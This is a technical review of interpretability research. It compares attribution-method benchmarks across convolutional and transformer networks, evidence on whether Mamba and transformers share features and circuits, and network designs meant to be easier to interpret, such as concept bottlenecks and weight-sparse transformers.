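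Six of the methods use gradients. They include integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ use feature maps. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, use attention. Occlusion, LIME and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, need only the network's scores.

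The benchmark covers five dimensions:

- Faithfulness: whether changing the pixels that a heatmap marks as important changes the network's output.
- Localisation: whether the heatmap falls on the object.
- Robustness: how little the heatmap changes when the photograph changes slightly.
- Complexity: how concentrated the heatmap is.
- Cost: how long one explanation takes.

Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran on only one of the seven transformers, ViT-B/16. Rollout takes its heatmap from a class token, an extra position that gathers information for the label, and the other six have no class token. AttnLRP has rules for standard attention but not for the modified kinds in the other six. Knowing that a network was a transformer was therefore not enough to tell whether a method designed for transformers would run on it.

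The table shows localisation scores for three of the other methods. The "in box" columns give the share of photographs in which the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. The "on object" columns give the share of the heatmap's brightness inside the object's exact outline.

| Network | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM, in box | Grad-CAM++, in box | Grad-CAM, on object | VarGrad, on object |
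|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken map | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
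| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random guess | – | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM put its brightest pixel in the box on most networks but did worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a calculation that takes less compute. EfficientViT has the final feature map that Grad-CAM requires, and at 7 by 7 cells it is the same size as Swin's, but its activations vary much less from cell to cell. Nishankar and colleagues think that linear attention spreads information over the whole map, so a bright cell no longer shows where in the photograph the evidence came from.

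Grad-CAM++ failed on ViT-B/16 for a different reason. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, whereas Grad-CAM++ weights each position by a ratio:

α = a / (2a + b)

Here a is a second derivative of the score and b is a sum involving third derivatives. If a is 1 and b is 0, the weight is 0.5. With a still at 1, the weight is 100 if b is −1.99 and −100 if b is −2.01, so a tiny change in the photograph can reverse the heatmap. Nishankar and colleagues argue that b is more likely to cancel 2a when every patch attends to every other, because b then combines many terms with different signs.

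The robustness scores fit this explanation. Under slight noise, Grad-CAM++ heatmaps had a sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50, 0.21 on Swin-B and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, where lower means more stable. A few photographs account for most of the ViT-B/16 score. In a second run on 100 photographs, the median was 2.0 and the worst case 523. That run also used a different implementation, and plain Grad-CAM's score on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27, so some apparent differences between architectures may come from the software.

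The researchers ranked the methods by the box score on each network and correlated the rankings. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The average correlation was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. The researchers conclude that rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers.

The benchmark includes only one convolutional network, so it can't show how much rankings vary among convolutional networks. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and size. They used publicly available trained networks, so differences in training may also affect the rankings.

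### How much comes from the measure

The box score is a lenient test. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, even though only 51% of the heatmap's brightness was on the object. A method's rank can also depend on the measure. On MobileViT-v2, SmoothGrad ranked third of six methods by the box score and last by the outline score.

The published scores allow a rough comparison of the two effects, since six methods have both scores on all eight networks. Within a single network, the rankings by box and by outline correlate at 0.71 on average. The next table gives the correlations between networks, calculated from the same scores.

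| Networks compared | Ranking by box | Ranking by outline |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, average over pairs | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| The six without linear attention, average over pairs | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The rankings changed more between networks than between measures, but most of the difference between networks came from the two EfficientViT models. The methods rank in much the same order on the other six networks under the stricter measure. Six methods are too few for precise figures, but the conclusion that localisation rankings do not transfer seems too broad, since it fits linear attention much better than transformers as a class.

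Robustness rankings carry over between some architectures but not others. Across the 11 methods that ran on every network, the sensitivity rankings for ResNet-50 and Swin-B correlate at 0.75, while those for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 correlate at −0.14. Replacing Grad-CAM's score on ViT-B/16 with its score from the second run raises the second correlation only to 0.08. An investigator who moves from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 could therefore rely on the old ranking for localisation but not for robustness.

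One measure of faithfulness could not rank the methods. It changes random sets of pixels and tests whether the effect on the network's score matches the importance the heatmap assigned to them. The methods' average scores on this measure ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, while scores for individual photographs typically varied by more than 0.2 around their average. A statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods were equally good. Rankings based on such a measure would differ between any two networks by chance, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to architecture. Nishankar and colleagues limit this criticism to the settings they used.

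### The LATEC benchmark

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion with an earlier and larger benchmark, LATEC. It evaluates 17 attribution methods with 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The data are images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), and each kind has three datasets and three architectures, including one transformer. The three attention-based methods apply only to transformers, and the researchers left out three methods for point clouds, so the total is 7,560 combinations of dataset, architecture, method and measure.

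Klein and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each architecture and report that the rankings usually carried over well, with only minimal differences. But the rankings of Grad-CAM and related methods varied more, possibly because the last layers of different networks represent different things. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also ranked differently on convolutional networks and transformers, especially for three-dimensional data.

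The second exception raises the question of what counts as the same method. The researchers used one set of LRP rules for convolutional networks and another for transformers, where the usual rules do not keep the total relevance constant. They also adapted Grad-CAM for transformers by using the absolute values of the activations, because otherwise the heatmaps would often have been empty. If such a method's ranking changes, the cause may be the new architecture or the changes needed to run the method on it.

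The two benchmarks' results conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that methods based on feature maps carry over poorly. LATEC's image transformer, DeiT, is close in design to ViT-B/16. LATEC has no measure of localisation and includes no image network with linear attention, the type of network that caused most of the disagreement in the newer benchmark. The correlation of 0.82 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on the outline score is consistent with Klein and colleagues' conclusion about these kinds of networks.

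LATEC also shows how much a ranking depends on the measure. Klein and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ranks that different measures gave the same method on the same architecture. For faithfulness on three-dimensional scans, this was 3.07 and 3.41 on the two convolutional networks and 3.61 on the transformer. For robustness, it was 3.47, 3.41 and 3.42. Random ranks would give about 4 for a list of 14 methods and 4.9 for a list of 17. The measures therefore agree only somewhat better than chance, and about equally on every architecture. The transformer's slightly higher figure for faithfulness may only reflect its longer list of methods.

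A method's rank can depend heavily on the measure of faithfulness, even when the architecture stays the same. One method, which combines attention with relevance propagation and runs only on transformers, ranked first of 17 on images by three measures and 16th or 17th by three others. Claims that a method moved several places between two architectures have to be judged against differences of this size.

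The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement about expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs. Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice, partly for its robustness. Nishankar and colleagues, who call it GradientSHAP, found it significantly less stable than the best method in their benchmark, but they measured robustness only by maximum sensitivity. On LATEC's images, expected gradients ranked only seventh by that measure, and it ranked high overall because it came first on three others.

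### Weak and strong universality

Agreement about attribution methods would not settle whether two networks work in the same way. Two heatmaps can mark the same dog even if one network recognises it by its outline and the other by its fur. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Goh and colleagues, proposes a version of universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. The hypothesis has a weak form, in which networks trained for the same task on the same data represent similar features, and a strong form, in which they also use those features in the same computation.

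Someone who wants to apply a finding about a transformer to Mamba might argue as follows:

1. The two networks learned the same task from the same data.
2. Networks that learn the same task from the same data represent the same features.
3. Networks that represent the same features compute their answers from them in the same way.
4. Therefore the two networks have the same mechanism.

Premise 2 is weak universality, and adding premise 3 gives the strong form. Most of the evidence on Mamba and transformers concerns premise 2.

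### Comparing the features of Mamba and a transformer

Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report almost complete agreement between the features of the two architectures. They ran Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, a small transformer, on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the middle layer of each model and recorded which features were active at each token. For every Mamba feature m, they then looked for the Pythia feature p with the highest Jaccard similarity:

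J(m,p) = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

If two features are each active on 100 tokens and share 50 of them, then J = 50/150 = 0.33. The researchers called a Mamba feature aligned if its best match scored above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features (99.98%) were aligned.

The percentage is much less impressive than it sounds, because even the best match scored only 0.41. At that score, two equally common features share about 58% of the tokens on which each is active. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the cut-off after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they acknowledge that they have no baseline for chance.

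Such a baseline matters because frequently active features overlap by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a share q of the tokens, their expected similarity is about q/(2 − q), which is 0.005 when q is 1% but 0.33 when q is 50%. The researchers counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero. Thousands of distinct, rarely active features would be unlikely to all have best matches between 0.35 and 0.41. Frequent activation would better explain that narrow range, although the study does not establish how often the features were active.

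Mamba's dictionary is also smaller, with 12,288 features to Pythia's 32,768, so each Mamba feature has many candidates to match. Several Mamba features can share the same match. Even if each one matched a different Pythia feature, 20,480 Pythia features (62.5%) would be left over. The result therefore describes only Mamba's features and does not show that the two dictionaries have the same contents.

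Unequal dictionary sizes also make the few exceptions harder to interpret. One poorly matched Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words. Its closest Pythia feature responded only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces unrelated details to share a feature. But a smaller dictionary could have the same effect on any network, so they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

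Earlier evidence for weak universality seems sturdier. According to Nagaraj and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wang, Ge and others, *Towards Universality*, also used SAEs to compare Mamba-130m with a Pythia model and found that their features were broadly similar. It matched features by the Pearson correlation of their activations:

similarity of feature m = max over p of corr(activation of m, activation of p)

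Correlation takes the strength of each activation into account and corrects for how often a feature is active. Two unrelated features that are each active on half the tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 but a correlation of about 0. Choosing the best match from thousands of candidates still raises the correlation a little, so it needs a baseline too.

A good baseline would compare two SAEs trained on the same network. Barez and colleagues report that such SAEs often share fewer than half their features when they start from different random weights. If a comparison between architectures finds 99.98% agreement, its criterion for a match is probably looser than the one used for the same-network comparisons. Low agreement between two architectures may partly be due to unstable SAEs.

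### The claim that only 5% of features transfer

Mohan and colleagues, who steered Mamba by amplifying its activations, state in an appendix that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. They also report an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23, and conclude that features that look alike often encode different information.

This appears to contradict the other two studies, but the comparisons differ in almost every respect.

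| | Nagaraj and colleagues | Wang, Ge and others | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compared with Mamba-130m | Pythia-70m | A Pythia model | GPT-2 Small |
| What the SAE does | Expands activations into a large dictionary | Separates activations into features | Compresses 768 values into 230 |
| What counts as agreement | Overlap of active tokens | Correlation of activations | "Transferable" features |
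| Result | 99.98% above the cut-off | Broad similarity | 5% transferable |

The compressing SAE summarizes the main ways activations vary, whereas the large dictionaries are meant to give each feature its own direction. One direction in the compressing SAE may combine several features, and there is no reason to expect the combinations to match across models. Mohan and colleagues do not define "transferable" where they give the figure, so it is hard to know what would have counted as success.

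Their comparison also doesn't satisfy premise 1. They describe GPT-2 Small as trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba-130M was trained on the Pile, a much larger and more varied collection. This difference in data could explain any difference in the features the models represent. The result is therefore only weak evidence against premise 2, which is about networks trained on the same data.

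Within the Mamba family, Mohan and colleagues found that 78% of features were preserved across model sizes, and that the bottleneck layer was always about 83 to 88% of the way through the network. The difference between the 78% and the 5% would suggest that architecture matters more than size if they measured both in the same way, but they do not make clear whether they did.

Their similarity figures are more useful than the 5%, because they distinguish when a feature is active from what the network uses it for. Suppose two networks each have a feature that is active on the names of countries. One network uses it to predict the name of the capital city, and the other uses it only to predict that the next word will start with a capital letter. The features are active on the same tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is 1, but a finding about what the first one does would be false of the second.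 High activation similarity together with low functional similarity would support premise 2 and undermine premise 3. The three studies are compatible on this reading, although the evidence for low functional similarity is thin.

### From shared features to shared computation

Nagaraj and colleagues infer from their measure of overlap in activity that circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering should work on state-space models with high fidelity. But these methods concern what a network does with its features, which overlap in activity does not show. The direct tests by Paulo and colleagues are better evidence on steering, and the later failures on Mamba-3 are a reason for caution.

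Mohan and colleagues also tested where the models store facts. They disabled parts of each network that seemed to hold factual knowledge and measured perplexity, which rises when a model assigns a lower probability to the right answer. In Mamba, perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact, by 46% to 475%. In the transformer, it rose for two and fell for seven. They take this as evidence that Mamba concentrates factual knowledge in a few overlapping subspaces while the transformer spreads it more widely.

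If the two interventions were equivalent, this result would count against premise 3, because both models complete factual sentences but rely on their parts differently. However, the researchers chose the Mamba parts by their sensitivity to the step size Δ, which a transformer does not have. A fall in perplexity after an intervention may also mean the intervention missed the parts that store the facts. The difference in training data is a problem here too.

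Induction is a clearer case because researchers know more about its steps. One step is a shift by one token, which an attention head performs in transformers and the short convolution performs in small Mamba models. Mohan and colleagues add that induction in Mamba builds up gradually and needs longer contexts, whereas attention lets a transformer copy a token at once. The two architectures use similar algorithms, which gives premise 3 some support, but they implement them with different parts, so an investigator who looked in Mamba for the attention head that shifts tokens would not find one.

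Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends partly on how detailed the description of a computation is. Both networks may find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed, but only the transformer does so with a head in one layer that writes the previous token into the residual stream and a head in a later layer that reads it. An investigator can use the general description to decide what to look for in a new network, but she needs the detailed one to know which part to patch or silence.

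A study from May 2026 suggests that the stage of processing also matters. The similarity between models' representations was 0.875 before the layers where the models reach a decision and 0.274 after them. The first figure supports premise 2 for the earlier layers, but the second is a reason to doubt that the models go on to use shared information in the same way. The study also found that single heads matter more in some variants of attention than in others. Silencing one head may therefore break a behaviour in one transformer but have little effect on another with a different kind of attention, even if both represent the input similarly.

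## Architectures designed to be easier to interpret

Transformers and Mamba models can both copy a repeated sequence, but they use different components to do it. Engineers chose those components mainly for accuracy and speed, but they could also choose a network's structure to make it easier to inspect. Shahroudnejad describes this approach, interpretability by design, as building explainability into a network instead of trying to explain one that has already been trained.

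Explaining a trained network leaves it unchanged but often relies on an approximation of it, such as the one a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides. A network designed to be interpretable avoids this approximation error because its interpretable parts perform the computation. But researchers have to train the new network, which may be less capable, and their findings may not apply to the systems people already use. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They think current designs make a network easier to analyse, but not immediately understandable.

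### Concept bottlenecks

Designers can decide in advance what a hidden layer represents, as the builders of some early speech models did. A concept bottleneck model applies this idea to a classifier. One network, g, predicts concepts that people have named, and another, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020. In one task, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs. A doctor who notices that the model missed a bone spur can correct the value for that concept and see how the grade changes.

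Training requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the final answer. If engineers train both networks together, they minimise

L(ŷ, y) + λ Σⱼ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Suppose a version of the toy classifier has five concepts: wheels, windows, fur, whiskers and tail. Cats and dogs have the same values for all five, so f should not be able to tell them apart. But f receives numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. If g outputs 0.99 for "fur" on cats and 0.90 on dogs, both values correctly indicate fur, and f can use the difference to separate the animals perfectly. With the usual logarithmic loss, the lower value raises the concept loss on a dog by only 0.095. Telling cats from dogs reduces the label loss by about 0.69 per animal, compared with guessing, so training favours this code unless λ is very large.

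Researchers call this leakage. It undermines the corrections that make the design attractive, because raising "fur" from 0.90 to 1 on a photograph of a dog would change the label to "cat". In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, whether it was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, both answers are no, so they don't help determine whether it is odd or even. The predicted probabilities for the two concepts still allowed better guesses than chance.

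Engineers can limit leakage by rounding each concept to 0 or 1, or by training f on the true concept values so that it never learns the code. Both remedies lower accuracy if the named concepts leave out something the label depends on. In the toy example, a classifier without leakage could do no better than chance at telling cats from dogs, so high accuracy on those photographs would suggest leakage.

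### Weight-sparse transformers

A concept bottleneck requires somebody to list the right concepts beforehand, which is hardly possible for a general language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead constrained the connections and let training determine the concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained decoder-only transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at exactly zero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many neurons would use up connections that the network needs for other purposes.

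After every training update, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It begins with a dense network and gradually keeps fewer weights, until about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is sparse in a different sense, because almost all its weights are nonzero.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation, with every other node held at its average activation. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. The researchers gave each node an on-off switch and trained the switches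 to reduce both the task loss and the size of the circuit. The sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type to the end of the string. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an investigator could plausibly trace all of these connections.

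Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. In a text of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But a nested list of 40 tokens with two open brackets has an average of 0.05, so the circuit should produce one closing bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found this error in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. These correct predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

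Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. In a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but the researchers found it hard to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the designers calls this a "terrible cost" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train a new model because the circuits are so clean.

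### Limiting which neurons are active

Anthropic researchers had tried in 2022 to make individual neurons more readable by changing the nonlinear function in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) computes

SoLU(u) = u ⊙ softmax(u)

For three neurons with sums of (4, 1, 1), the softmax is about (0.91, 0.045, 0.045). Multiplying each sum by its softmax value gives outputs of about (3.64, 0.045, 0.045). The largest neuron keeps most of its value and the others fall almost to zero, which reduces the benefit of spreading a feature over several neurons.

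SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept. But Barez and colleagues explain that the weakly active neurons remained polysemantic, with many features compressed into them, and that a later normalisation step could amplify their outputs. For example, rescaling a vector to length 1 turns (0.04, 0.03) into (0.8, 0.6). The features that SoLU had not made readable were now in small activations, where an investigator looking for strong responses would probably miss them.

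Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, block this route by setting the small activations to exactly zero. Their five-layer language model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token:

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(max(0, V_in x))

They tested 100 neurons much as Herbst and colleagues tested experts. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same prediction loss and 66.7% for neurons from a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50%. The extra neurons therefore explain only a small part of the improvement.

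Small groups of neurons could also reproduce the model's predictions. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the next word's original probability, and the median circuit had 12. For a separate prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". When those 11 were silenced, "eat" kept about a fifth of its probability, so other neurons can partly replace them.

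The model is mainly meant for testing other methods. The output of each feed-forward layer is a sum of at most eight known vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether SAEs and transcoders recover them. They gave both methods 8,192 features, with eight active at a time, so either could in principle have recovered the vectors exactly. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE (1 is a perfect match). The transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates, which might give it an unfair advantage, but it still scored higher than the SAE when the researchers changed its activation rule.

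They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what each dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron responded to body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. However, the dense layer was trained to copy a wider one, so the experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that ordinary networks acquire them this way.

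### Geometric routing

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, constrain the experts in an MoE model. Each of their experts has rank one, meaning that it reads a token's vector h along a single direction d and writes along a single direction u:

Δh = w · u · SiLU(d·h)

Here w is the weight from the router, and SiLU is a nonlinear function. The model has eight layers with 1,024 experts each. The router represents tokens and experts as directions in the same 64-dimensional space and picks the experts closest to the token. An investigator can therefore compare experts by their positions.

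Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction". To find out what the experts do, they projected each output direction onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and inspected the ten words that direction promoted most.

| Kind of expert | Share of the 8,192 experts |
|---|---|
| Clear specialists, such as one for "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier" | about 15% |
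| Experts that read one concept and write another | 8% |
| Experts for very frequent words and fragments left by the tokenizer | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic experts | 65% |

The construction guarantees one direction for reading and one for writing, but it does not guarantee a single meaning. An ordinary feed-forward neuron also reads along one direction and writes along one, and many such neurons are polysemantic. The phrase "monosemantic by construction" is therefore misleading, and the reported 15% describes the result better.

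The labels of some experts predict the effect of intervening on them. Moving the router towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Overwriting the output direction of a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on other prompts. But blocking an expert for numbers, or one for connectives such as "moreover", changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected those experts for the test prompts.

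The comparison with blocking random experts is weak for the same reason. Blocking them had no effect, but the router uses only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts per token, so most random experts would not have been running anyway. Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge that an ordinary router allows comparable steering. The only advantage they claim for their design is transparency, because an investigator can use the experts' positions to find relevant ones without running test prompts.

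### Does a readable structure settle the matter?

The case for designing networks in these ways could be put as follows:

1. The network consists of parts and connections that people can read.
2. The network uses each part as its label suggests.
3. Therefore, someone who reads the parts and connections knows how the network computes its answers.

Designers can ensure that premise 1 is true, but they have to test premise 2. Leakage makes premise 2 false for some concept bottlenecks, even when every concept prediction is accurate. A language model's designers do not assign labels beforehand, so researchers have to infer them from the trained network and can get them wrong.

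*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results on weight-sparse transformers but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. This worry is reasonable because the extraction method searches for a small set of nodes that can do the task while the other nodes are fixed at their averages, and that set might solve the task differently from the complete model. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit's nodes severely harms performance, so those nodes matter, but they accept that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted errors in the complete model, but this evidence covers only one circuit.

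Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds:

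recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule holds − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001. The recovery is 0.9, the fraction of the increase that is undone. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not hold should recover little. If it lowers the loss to 2.009, the recovery is 0.1. A rule passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule holds for no more than half of all tokens. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule.

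| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity helps. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no rule that works reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say their figures are a lower bound, because the rules are short programs about nearby tokens and cannot express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

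Sparsity may help less in other kinds of network. In one comparison of image models, circuits in the sparse networks had about 2.5 times fewer connections than those in the dense ones. But the sparse networks did not consistently have more selective neurons, better SAE features or better attribution maps.

### From small models to large ones

All the language models built with these designs are small. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested models with at most 84 million parameters, and they make no claims about larger models or about experts with more than one direction. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a leading commercial model with their method. They hope to build a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to learn from them which circuit patterns to look for in dense models. Applying the findings to dense models depends on both kinds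 of model sharing such patterns, and the bracket error that occurred in both is some evidence that they do.

Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between them. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These results show that a useful translation is possible, but they don't show that the dense model contains an equally small circuit, because training forces the two models to correspond. They suggest using bridges to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because explaining everything a large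 model does would take too many resources.

Korznikov and colleagues are more hopeful about training larger models to their design. They trained 35 versions with different numbers of neurons and fitted the loss with

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons in a feed-forward layer divided by 256, and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. But all the models in the fit have five layers and learned from children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, and those may be the features that are hardest to separate.

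Adapting a trained model could avoid some of the drawbacks of training an interpretable one from scratch. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model until each attention head attended to only a few tokens. The model performed almost as well as before, and its attribution graphs became simpler. The method solves only part of the problem because it leaves the feed-forward layers as they were.

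Small models are more convincing as tests of interpretability methods than as evidence that large models can be made readable. Even with the right number of features, the right number of active features and data that fitted its assumptions exactly, the SAE did not recover the true vectors well. Larger models are unlikely to offer easier conditions. It is harder to extrapolate from a design's success on children's stories or short Python tasks because, as Gao and colleagues concede, more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
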